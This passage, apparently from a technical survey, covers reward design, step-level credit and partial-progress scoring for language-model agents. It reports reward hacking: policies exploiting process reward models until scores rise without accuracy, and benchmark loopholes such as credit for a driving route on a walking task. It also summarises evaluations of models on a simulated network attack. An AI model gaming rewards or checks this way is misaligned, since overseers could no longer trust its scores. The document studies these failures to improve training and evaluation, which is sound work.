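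Penalties for length and tool calls can make an agent skip useful steps. Suppose a correct refund earns a reward of 1, opening the refund rules raises the success rate from 90% to 93%, and each tool call carries a penalty of 0.05. The best policy is then to skip the rules, because the expected gain of 0.03 is smaller than the penalty. This penalty would be appropriate if the shop preferred saving one call per request to getting three more refunds right in every hundred, since it would then be part of the goal rather than a training aid.

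With GRPO, even a tiny penalty per turn can have a large effect on training. Suppose each turn subtracts 0.01 from the reward, seven attempts fail after 20 turns, and an eighth gives up after two. The seven each get a reward of −0.20, and the eighth gets −0.02. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt that gave up has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would have without the penalty. A penalty of 0.0001 per turn would produce the same advantage. If a task is so hard that most groups contain only failures, training on those groups would teach the agent to give up sooner. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the effect stays proportional to the penalty.

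Format bonuses have a similar effect at first. If all eight answers are wrong and four use the required tags, the tags alone determine the advantages. Once every answer uses the tags, subtracting the group average cancels the bonus. R1-Zero learned well with equal weight on format and correctness, but a poor balance can reward a wrong answer as much as a correct one. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses three basic terms that give a wrong answer in perfect format a reward of 3.0 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 3.5. A correct answer with one missing tag gets the same reward, provided the program can still read it.

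With these three terms, a small Llama model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.609 on grade-school mathematics. Ahmadi and colleagues then had another language model write 50 more reward terms and tested combinations of them. The best combination reached 0.795, but a random set of five scored only 0.047. The 0.795 is probably somewhat too high because they selected the terms by their scores on the same test questions, but that does not explain the random set's low score. The model answered each question in a single response, so the experiment does not measure how such terms affect an agent over many turns.

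## Where does step-level credit come from, and does it help agents?

Developers who write bonuses by hand have to decide in advance which steps matter. They can also estimate each step's contribution using human judgments, repeated runs of the agent or a trained model. These methods measure different things, and a score that works for selecting good solutions can still fail as a training reward.

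### Human labels for single steps

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) is an early comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. On grade-school mathematics, the two led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on final answers needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The best results reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

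Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human step labels, released as PRM800K, and trained a process reward model on them. When choosing among many solutions to each competition problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment used both models only to select from finished solutions and did not train a policy on the step scores, so it could not show whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

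Chen and colleagues note that agent developers can't pay for labeling on this scale for every task, and describe most later work as an attempt to get step scores without human labels. The labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong reference answers affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K.

### Continuing many times from the same point

A program can estimate a turn's effect by having the agent finish the task several times from the state before the turn and several times from the state after it. Each state's value is the share of its runs that succeed, and the turn's credit is the value after the turn minus the value before it.

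Suppose that at turn 3 the kettle agent skips the refund rules and promises the customer a store gift card. From the state before this turn, four of eight continuations end in a correct refund, so the value is 0.5. From the state after it, only one of eight does, because the agent reads the rules late and corrects itself. The value is now 0.125, and the turn's credit is

0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

GRPO would give this turn the same advantage as the correct lookups before it.

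Eight continuations from each state give only a rough estimate. The standard error of this difference is about 0.21, so the difference is less than two standard errors from zero. With 64 continuations from each state and the same success rates, the standard error would be 0.075.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the task. For a software repair of 64 turns, running eight continuations from the state before each turn takes 16,640 turns, the same as 260 complete attempts. The developer could have used the computation for scoring this one attempt to run 32 new groups of eight attempts instead. Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematics, therefore uses continuations to produce labels for a process reward model, which can then score new solutions without further continuations.

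A continuation estimate also depends on the agent that makes the continuations. A correct step receives negative credit if it leads to a part of the task that this agent handles badly, and a mistake loses little credit if the agent usually recovers from it. The estimates therefore go out of date as the agent improves.

### Why a text record may not be enough

Continuations are comparable only if they start from the same state. If the first one refunds the kettle and nobody resets the database, the second starts with the kettle already refunded.

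Zhang states this condition precisely. One branch runs the agent's actual action from the state just before a step, and the other restores that state and runs a reference action. After that, both branches must use the same policy, turn limit, reward check and treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect, which means it is right on average, though a few runs can still be far off.

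The effect always depends on the chosen reference. The refund calculation compares promising a gift card with whatever the agent would usually do at turn 3. If the reference is instead opening the refund rules, and seven of eight continuations succeed after that, the effect of the promise is 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75. Both results are correct because they measure different comparisons.

Without restoring the state, even the sign of the effect can be impossible to determine. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability and does not appear in the text. The recorded action always equals the hidden variable, and the recorded reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit this record:

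| Hidden variable | Recorded action and reward | Reward of the other action, world A | Reward of the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 0, reward 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Action 1, reward 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 earns 0.5 on average, so the effect of action 1 is +0.5. In world B, the averages are reversed and the effect is −0.5. Both worlds produce identical records, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the worlds apart. The same problem could arise with transcripts of human support staff who use an account flag to choose the refund tool that works for that account, if the transcripts omit the flag. A model that learned step credit from those transcripts could prefer the wrong tool.

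The example shows that a large set of logs can't replace a test in which someone restores the state and changes the action. It is an extreme case, so it doesn't show that estimates from text are usually wrong. Such a test is fairly easy in a simulated shop, where a program can copy the database and the conversation, but it may be impossible on a live website. Giving the model the saved text again does not restore the website and may not reproduce the model's exact internal state. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance.

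### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

If several attempts in a group reach the same state, a program can compare what they did next without extra runs. Suppose four of eight refund attempts open the same order page. Two then read the refund rules and succeed, and two refund to a gift card and fail. The average reward for these four attempts is 0.5, so reading the rules gets a credit of +0.5 and refunding to a gift card gets −0.5.

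Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which adds such comparisons to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. They reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on web shopping, with the same number of attempts. PGPO's potentials depend on the same kind of coincidence.

The method needs states that recur, which are common in small household or shop simulations. It also has to treat states that look the same as equal, so if one of the four attempts had already canceled another order by mistake, that attempt's failure would count against whatever it did on the order page.

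### Models that score steps

A process reward model reads the trajectory once, without the continuations, and after each step outputs a probability that the step is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes the usual training data as solutions in which a label marks the first wrong step. The model's probability that the first error is at step j is the product of its probabilities that each earlier step is right and that step j is wrong. For example, if it rates three refund turns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its probability that the first error is at turn 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Training increases this probability if the label is at turn 3.

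Other process reward models learn from continuations to estimate the chance of eventual success. The two kinds can score a wrong step differently if the agent would later correct it. AgentPRM, which Chen and colleagues describe as a process reward model built for agents, scores turns by their promise and progress.

Implicit step rewards need only final results. The developer trains a language model so that the sum

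β · Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

over a whole response predicts whether the response is correct. Here π is the model in training, π_ref a fixed reference model and β a scaling constant. The part of the sum that belongs to one step serves as that step's reward. This is cheap, but the labels check only the total, so the division among steps depends on how the model generalizes.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

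- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels do not scale.
- A learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it costs more computation and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek still considered such models useful for choosing among finished responses. For agents, defining a step is largely solved because each tool call is a natural boundary, but the other two problems remain.

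### What happens when a policy trains on step scores

Gadetsky and colleagues tested DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking by training two process reward models. They trained one on the human labels in PRM800K and the other on the same solutions without the labels. For the second, they placed plus and minus markers after the steps of several solutions, calculated the probability a language model assigned to each pattern of markers, and trained the reward model to predict the most probable pattern.

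Both chose the best of eight solutions about equally well, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy on three mathematics tests. All ten process reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect choices would have scored 69.1%.

When used as training rewards, the human-labeled model's scores caused Qwen2.5-Math-7B to collapse within 50 iterations and the 1.5B version after several hundred. With the unlabeled model's scores, both finished training without signs of hacking. Policies trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked both scorers. The hacking occurred even though the method used roughly the minimum of the step scores as the return instead of their sum, which prevents a policy from compensating for one bad step with many easy ones.

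The difference between the two scorers is still largely unexplained, but it shows that accuracy at selecting solutions, the test Lightman and colleagues used, is weak evidence of how reliable a scorer will be in training.

Training on the unlabeled scores also worked better than training on a correct outcome check. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on the three tests after training on the scores, compared with 43.2% after training on final answers. The gain was only 1.7 points for the 7B math model. The scorer had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the smaller policy, so part of the gain may come from the scorer's knowledge of mathematics.

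*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model from Skywork. On AIME 2025 problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641, while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. Rephrasing the responses without changing their mathematical content lowered the reward to 0.472, which erased 43% of the gain. This suggests that the policy had learned a style that the reward model scored highly.

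The other 57% persisted after the rephrasing, but accuracy didn't rise, so it was hardly an improvement in reasoning either. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a process reward model served as the outcome reward, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. They also report that a process reward model kept fixed during training becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

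### TRACE: credit from the probability of the right answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assigns step-level credit without training a scorer. Its agents search a collection of documents for a short answer. The developer knows the answer during training, so a language model can estimate how much each search result helps in reaching it.

1. The program divides an attempt at its tool calls.
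2. After each tool's reply, a frozen copy of the starting policy reads the trajectory so far. The program records the average log-probability ℓ that this copy gives to the tokens of the correct answer.
3. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1. It becomes smaller as the answer becomes easier to predict.
4. The credit of a turn is log(d before / d after).

A turn that halves the gap receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.0 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A repeated search that adds nothing receives 0, and a turn that makes the correct answer less likely receives negative credit. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so, as with potential-based shaping, an agent can't increase its total just by adding turns.

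A search often lists a useful page that the agent opens only later. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Turns near the end also receive a share of the final outcome. These two additions give up the exact cancellation. The program then combines the result with GRPO's advantage:

advantage of a turn = GRPO advantage + 0.2 × turn credit.

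Turn credits may matter most in groups where every attempt fails. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, but the turn credits are not, so the policy can still learn which searches brought it closer to the answer. In a group with some successes, a useful turn in a failed attempt often keeps a negative advantage. For example, if the GRPO advantage is −0.58 and the turn credit is 0.69, their weighted sum is still −0.44.

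The paper's published examples show how the credits work on single attempts. In one, the agent had to name the manager of a program to prevent suicides on the railways. The search earned +1.63, two pages without the name earned −1.03 and −1.04, and the page with the name earned +6.05. These one-step credits look sensible. The three-turn average changes them considerably:

| Turn | One-step credit | Credit after averaging |
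|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.63 | +0.06 |
| Opens a page without the name | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Opens another page without it | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Opens the page with the name | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The two useless page views now receive more credit than the search, because the decisive page lies just outside the search's window. Such errors may average out over many attempts. Turn credits raised accuracy from 30.0% without them to as much as 35.6% with a moderate window, but accuracy fell to 28.9% with the longest window.

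In a failed example, the agent had to count how many of three women had a certain surname. It searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no match and later answered 0 instead of 2. The search received a credit of −4.05. Looking for the name was reasonable, but the agent wrongly treated the missing match as proof. The frozen model seems to have made the same mistake, since its probability for the correct answer fell at that point. By Zhang's standard, such a credit is evidence only about the scoring model until someone compares it with continuations from restored states.

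Tao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between an attempt's summed credits and its success. This correlation does not test whether individual turns are credited correctly, because the sum depends only on the first and last states.

### How much TRACE improves search agents

Tao and colleagues trained 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on artificial questions that each require at least two documents. The agents could search, open a page or find text on it, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt and eight attempts per question. The outcome reward required an exact match with the answer and gave a small amount for correct formatting. All the methods in the table started from the same model and used the same questions, tools and outcome reward. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole response can change, instead of limiting this for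 each token.

| Method | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average of four tests | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Like the training tasks, BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, while the other three tests use the open web. TRACE scored higher than GRPO on all four tests at both model sizes. Its scores also began to rise earlier, and the 30B TRACE model was more accurate after 160 training steps than the outcome-reward baseline was after 200.

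Most of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 that the paper emphasizes comes from reinforcement learning in general. GRPO alone reaches 30.0, so the turn credits add 5.6 of the 28.4 points. Each variant's result comes from a single training run, and because the test has only 830 questions, sampling error alone gives each BrowseComp-Plus score a standard error of about 1.6 points. The advantage is more credible because it appears consistently across tests and model sizes, but its exact size is uncertain. TRACE also scores well below Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30B search agent trained differently, which averages 58.4.

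GiGPO did worse than GRPO on every test, the opposite of its results on household tasks and shopping. This is likely because two agents searching thousands of documents rarely see the same thing, so GiGPO finds few states to compare, and the small groups it does find add noise.

TRACE depends on short answers that the developer knows in advance. Software can be repaired in many ways, so the probability of one reference patch is a poor measure of whether the agent is close to a different patch that also works. Tao and colleagues suggest using signals from running the code instead.

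### Evidence against adding step scores

A general LLM judge seems to be a weaker source of step scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about long documents. One run used a reward based on the final answer, and a second added a score from DeepSeek-V3.2 for whether the model's reasoning was coherent and combined the evidence correctly. After 50 training steps, the run with the added score averaged 56.29 over seven tests, compared with 57.58 for the run without it, and scored lower on six of them.

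Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores were noisy because the judge had no list of the correct evidence, and that varied training questions had already made the outcome reward informative. The loss of 1.29 points is small enough that another pair of runs might reverse it. The tasks also involved long inputs rather than many turns of action, so the result is weak evidence about agents.

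Their other results support improving the training data before the reward. Training on the same questions, with rewards for final answers only, raised an existing search agent's score from 66.1 to 70.9 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 27 to 34 on BrowseComp.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) is the source of a common claim that small models need staged rewards and large ones need simpler dense rewards.

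*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* found that smaller models did best on travel-planning tasks with a curriculum reward, which guides the model in stages. The largest model in that comparison, with 7 billion parameters, did best with a dense reward that adds up detailed partial scores. A reward given only for complete success was competitive but was not the best at any size.

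However, on information-seeking tasks outside travel planning, the dense reward left the 7B model well below its accuracy before reinforcement learning. A reward with fewer intermediate scores did almost as well on travel planning and preserved the model's general ability. A 7B model is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about which reward suits a frontier model.

### Did the comparisons use equal computation?

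Step scores take computation that a developer could spend on more attempts or longer training. None of the main comparisons fully accounts for this.

| Comparison | Same in both runs | Extra work for step scores |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE and GRPO (Tao and colleagues) | Starting model, questions, attempts per question, outcome reward | A frozen copy of the policy reads every attempt |
| Unlabeled step scores and outcome check (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Starting model, problems, training settings | A 14B model scores every step |
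| Judge score and no judge score (Xu and colleagues) | Starting model, questions, 50 training steps | DeepSeek-V3.2 grades the reasoning |
| GiGPO and GRPO (Tao and colleagues) | Starting model, questions, attempts per question, outcome reward | Almost none |

Equal computation would only strengthen Xu and colleagues' negative result, because the run without the judge could have trained for longer. TRACE probably adds only modest computation, since processing an attempt takes much less time than generating it one token at a time. The advantage of the unlabeled step scores is harder to interpret, because a 14B model processes every solution from a 1.5B policy. GiGPO comes closest to a comparison at equal computation. It beat GRPO on tasks where attempts often return to the same states and lost to it in open-ended search.

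## How can partial progress on an unfinished task be scored?

Long tasks produce few successes in evaluation, just as they do in training. Suppose a single wrong step ruins a 50-step task, and one agent gets 90% of its steps right while another gets 85% right. More often than not, both agents will finish none of 108 such tasks. But the first completes 9.0 steps on average before its first mistake and the second 5.7, so counting those steps would usually show which agent is better.

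Partial scores can also reveal a difference between agents on real benchmarks when their completion counts are too close to do so. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer on 108 tasks, which each take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and MiniMax M3 completed five, a difference that could easily be chance. Their partial scores were 41.5% and 22.3%, a gap of about three standard errors even if scores varied between tasks as widely as possible.

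To score unfinished work, a test designer has to divide the task into parts, find a way to check each part and decide how much each one counts.

### Milestones and chains

One way to score partial progress is to check it against an ordered list of milestones. In *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for teams of agents, a language model turns a question, its correct answer and a person's solution steps into at most five milestones. A language model is then prompted to compare the agent's log with this list and mark a milestone as achieved if there is clear evidence of the intended result. The milestones describe results rather than particular tools, so an agent can choose how to reach them.

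A long task with a fixed sequence of steps can be scored by the number of steps completed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts.

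The average doesn't show how those attempts differed. The three finished attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the six-step gap therefore comes from the finished attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. The number of finished attempts is more useful than the average for judging the risk of a complete attack.

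A chain also provides no information about steps the agent never reached. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, which targeted industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack the control systems. *OSWorld 2.0* addresses this by labeling each type of difficulty in a run as handled, blocked or untested. A difficulty is untested if the run failed earlier for another reason or bypassed it.

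### PaperBench's tree of requirements

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree, written with one of the paper's authors. The top of the tree is the whole replication, its branches are the main contributions, and its leaves are requirements that a grader can pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves of three types:

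- Code development leaves ask whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution leaves ask whether a particular experiment ran.
- Result match leaves ask whether the output reproduces a finding of the paper.

The evaluators run each submission on a fresh machine before grading, so an agent cannot pass off numbers it typed in as the output of an experiment. An LLM judge then gives each leaf 0 or 1, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's.

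Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 2 and a secondary one with weight 1. Each has a code leaf and an execution leaf with weight 1 and a result leaf with weight 2. The agent writes the code for both but runs only the main experiment, and the result does not match. The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.50 and the secondary one 1/4 = 0.25. The replication score is

(2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25)/3 = 0.42.

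A leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path, so the main result is worth 2/3 × 2/4, or one third. Splitting a code leaf into ten smaller ones makes the grading more detailed without increasing code's share of the total. In a flat list of equally weighted checkpoints, the same split would make code's share much larger.

The best judge that Starace and colleagues considered affordable reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades of individual rubric leaves, compared with 0.49 for random grading. The judge cost about $66 per submission, while an expert would need tens of hours to grade one.

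### Weights can decide the ranking

PaperBench weights requirements by importance, not by difficulty. People can reasonably disagree about importance, and that disagreement can change which agent scores higher. In this invented example, agent A writes a lot of code but gets few results right, while agent B writes less code but gets more results right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Code requirements met | 90% | 50% |
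| Execution requirements met | 50% | 50% |
| Result requirements met | 10% | 40% |
| Score if code, execution and results count 60, 20 and 20 | 66% | 48% |
| Score if they count 20, 20 and 60 | 34% | 44% |

Neither agent has replicated the paper, so a pass-or-fail score would be 0 for both. The first set of weights suits someone who wants a draft to build on, and the second suits someone who wants to know whether the findings hold.

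Partial credit for easy early steps can also rank an agent that never finishes a task above one that finishes half the time. Suppose an expense claim has ten equally weighted checkpoints. The first seven involve opening the portal, finding the receipts and filling in known details. The last three involve correcting an amount, taking account of an email that arrives during the work and submitting the claim. One agent always stops after the first seven, so it scores 70% without ever submitting a claim. Another finishes half its claims and stops after two checkpoints on the rest, so it scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%.

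Giving the first seven checkpoints 4 points each and the last three 24 each changes the scores to 28% and 54%. But the designer needs to know which steps are easy, and the easy steps can change with the next model. Under either set of weights, readers could have seen the difference from the number of finished claims.

### Scoring each step in OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' progress through 305 computer tasks with 2,814 subgoals. A language model drafted the subgoals from each task's overall goal, and people checked and corrected them. The benchmark keeps only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another, so an agent has to complete the earlier ones first.

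Annotators then went through recorded trajectories and marked which subgoal each step targeted and whether that subgoal was feasible. A subgoal could be infeasible because it required a menu option that did not exist, for example. If the subgoal was feasible, they also marked whether the step made progress on it or completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer labeled the same trajectory independently before seeing the annotator's work, so Wang and colleagues could measure how often two people agreed.

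They also tested LLM judges on the same labels. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, received each trajectory with all its screenshots in a single request. The table uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels.

| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
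| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognizing completed subgoals. Over whole trajectories, it got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for people. It is much worse at recognizing infeasible subgoals, which it reported in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Wang and colleagues suggest that these labels are more subjective, because an option that seems to be missing may be in a menu nobody has opened yet. This weakness matters less for the main score, which uses the human labels to decide which subgoals count.

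The step labels show behavior that checking only the final state would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. When a subgoal was infeasible, Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8. The labels also help explain failures. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's, often because M3 clicked in the wrong place. The judge is weak at assessing feasibility and progress, so small differences in these measures are unreliable, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

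Here too, the ranking depends on whether we count fully completed tasks or individual subgoals. Opus 4.8 completed all feasible subgoals in 77.7% of tasks, the highest share of any model, compared with 74.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna completed 93.2% of all feasible subgoals, compared with 86.7% for Opus 4.8. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Opus 4.8 would have missed about 60% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Luna about 27%. So Luna probably got closer to finishing the tasks it failed. The difference in fully completed tasks could be due to chance.

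The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may also have favored models from its own family. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a concern because it ranked itself below four other models on complete tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 models rank highest by share of subgoals completed. They may be better at finishing single subgoals, and human labels on a sample of these runs would help determine whether the judge was biased.

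### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores for the same runs. Its binary score counts a task only if the agent completes all of it. Its partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Programs check most of these in the computer's final state, in no fixed order. LLM judges with yes-or-no checklists account for 11.5% of the total score.

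If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent passes each one with an independent probability of 0.95, the agent averages a partial score of 95% but completes about 25% of tasks. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest binary score, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete.

| Model and setting | Binary score | Partial score |
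|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than both Opus 4.7 settings but completes fewer tasks than either. The partial scores in the last four rows are almost equal, so they give little indication of which of these agents completes more tasks.

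In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for its later model GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Because this is a partial score on a subset of tasks, the difference from 20.6% does not measure progress. The 54.8% is more comparable, but it comes from all 108 tasks and a different setup. A better comparison is the 65.7% OpenAI reported for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 6.9 points below Astra's score.

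Two results can use the same score definitions but different graders and tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the same two scores on all 108 tasks, but it lets the agent run shell commands as well as use the screen. Its evaluator runs on Qwen3.7-Plus, the same model as the agent, whereas the original evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Partial credit also gives an agent more ways to earn points without doing the task, as milestone bonuses do in training. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where checking only the waypoints would give credit for a driving route. The paper reports searching for such loopholes by hand, with tests written by coding agents, and by reading agents' runs.

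### Does partial progress predict full success?

Across the nine model settings in the *OSWorld 2.0* results, the binary and partial scores have a correlation of 0.93. Much of this correlation comes from three weak models that score low on both. The two scores also come from the same runs, so the correlation does not show that an agent with a higher partial score today will finish more tasks later. On the longest tasks, completion fell to nearly zero even though partial scores stayed high.

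Two results in PaperBench suggest that early progress can be a poor guide to later performance. In one test, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% when only code counted, but its code-only and full scores had a correlation of just 0.48. In a longer run, o1 was ahead of human researchers after an hour, but its score mostly stopped rising then, and the humans overtook it after a day. These models are old, and the full score also measures partial progress, so neither result directly tests whether partial progress predicts completion.

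Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested a more direct prediction. They used a method by Phuong and colleagues that starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated chance of finishing is the product of the success rates:

P(finish) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

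where Mᵢ means that the agent has completed milestone i. For example, if each of four milestones has a 30% success rate, the estimate is 0.8%. Measuring this directly would take about 123 full attempts for each expected success, but 100 attempts at each milestone would produce about 30 successes per milestone.

Højmark and colleagues compared these estimates with 100 full attempts at each of ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated success. Agents had found correct answers by routes that the milestones did not include. The tasks were chosen for their strict order, so the underestimate could be larger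 on open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

Multiplying success rates can also give a wrong estimate when successes depend on a shared cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden condition makes every step succeed or every step fail. If the condition is favorable 30% of the time, the agent has a 30% success rate on separate tests of each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives 9%, but the agent finishes the task 30% of the time. Starting later tests from the agent's own successful attempts, as Højmark and colleagues did, can reduce this error if the saved state preserves the condition, but starting from a state prepared by a person would not reduce it.

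The prediction also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an evaluator tests a dangerous task with four milestones, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many more tries the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169 tries, each at a single milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has reached, the limit is only 10. Both limits assume that no other route exists and that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points. The milestone tests cannot be used to check either assumption.

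## How does an LLM judge produce a score, and which biases distort it?

PaperBench and OSWorld 2.0 use LLM judges for requirements that a program can't easily check. A judge's verdict depends on the quality of the work, but also on which model is judging, how its instructions are worded and what evidence is in its prompt.

Zheng and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 graded other models' answers in conversations. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 agreed with people on writing and role-play about as often as people agreed with one another. It agreed less often on mathematics and reasoning, where including a reference answer in the prompt reduced its failures.

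### What each protocol shows the judge

| Protocol | The judge sees | The judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The task and one attempt | A number, such as 1 to 7 |
| Choice between two | The task and two attempts | The better one, or a tie |
| Comparison with a reference | The question, one answer and the correct answer | Yes or no |
| Rubric | The task, one attempt and a list of criteria | Yes or no for each criterion |
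| Judge with tools | Any of these, plus the results of its own tool calls | Any of these |

Single scores suit GRPO because the judge gives each attempt a number in one call. But the scale is vague, and one judge may give a correct but curt refund message 5 out of 7 where another gives 6. Asking the judge to choose between two attempts avoids the scale, and *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which such choices matched human judgment better on some subjective tasks. However, the choice doesn't show whether either attempt was good enough. If both agents refund the kettle to a gift card, one can still win. Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts also takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

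A reference answer gives the judge information that the agent did not have. The judge can then accept a correct answer that is written differently from the reference, such as the decimal that an answer matcher rejected because the reference was a fraction.

A judge scoring an agent also needs the list of available tools. Without it, the judge can't tell whether an agent that declined a request lacked the right tool or overlooked it. Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, therefore gives every judge the tool descriptions, the conversation and the complete trajectory.

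A judge without tools is limited to what the record contains. If the record of the gift-card run includes the closing message but not the details of the refund call, nothing in it shows that the money went to the wrong place. A judge with tools could open the order and find out. Those tools should be read-only, because otherwise the judge could change the state it is grading. Using tools also makes each verdict cost more, and the judge may look up the wrong thing.

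### From a rubric to a reward

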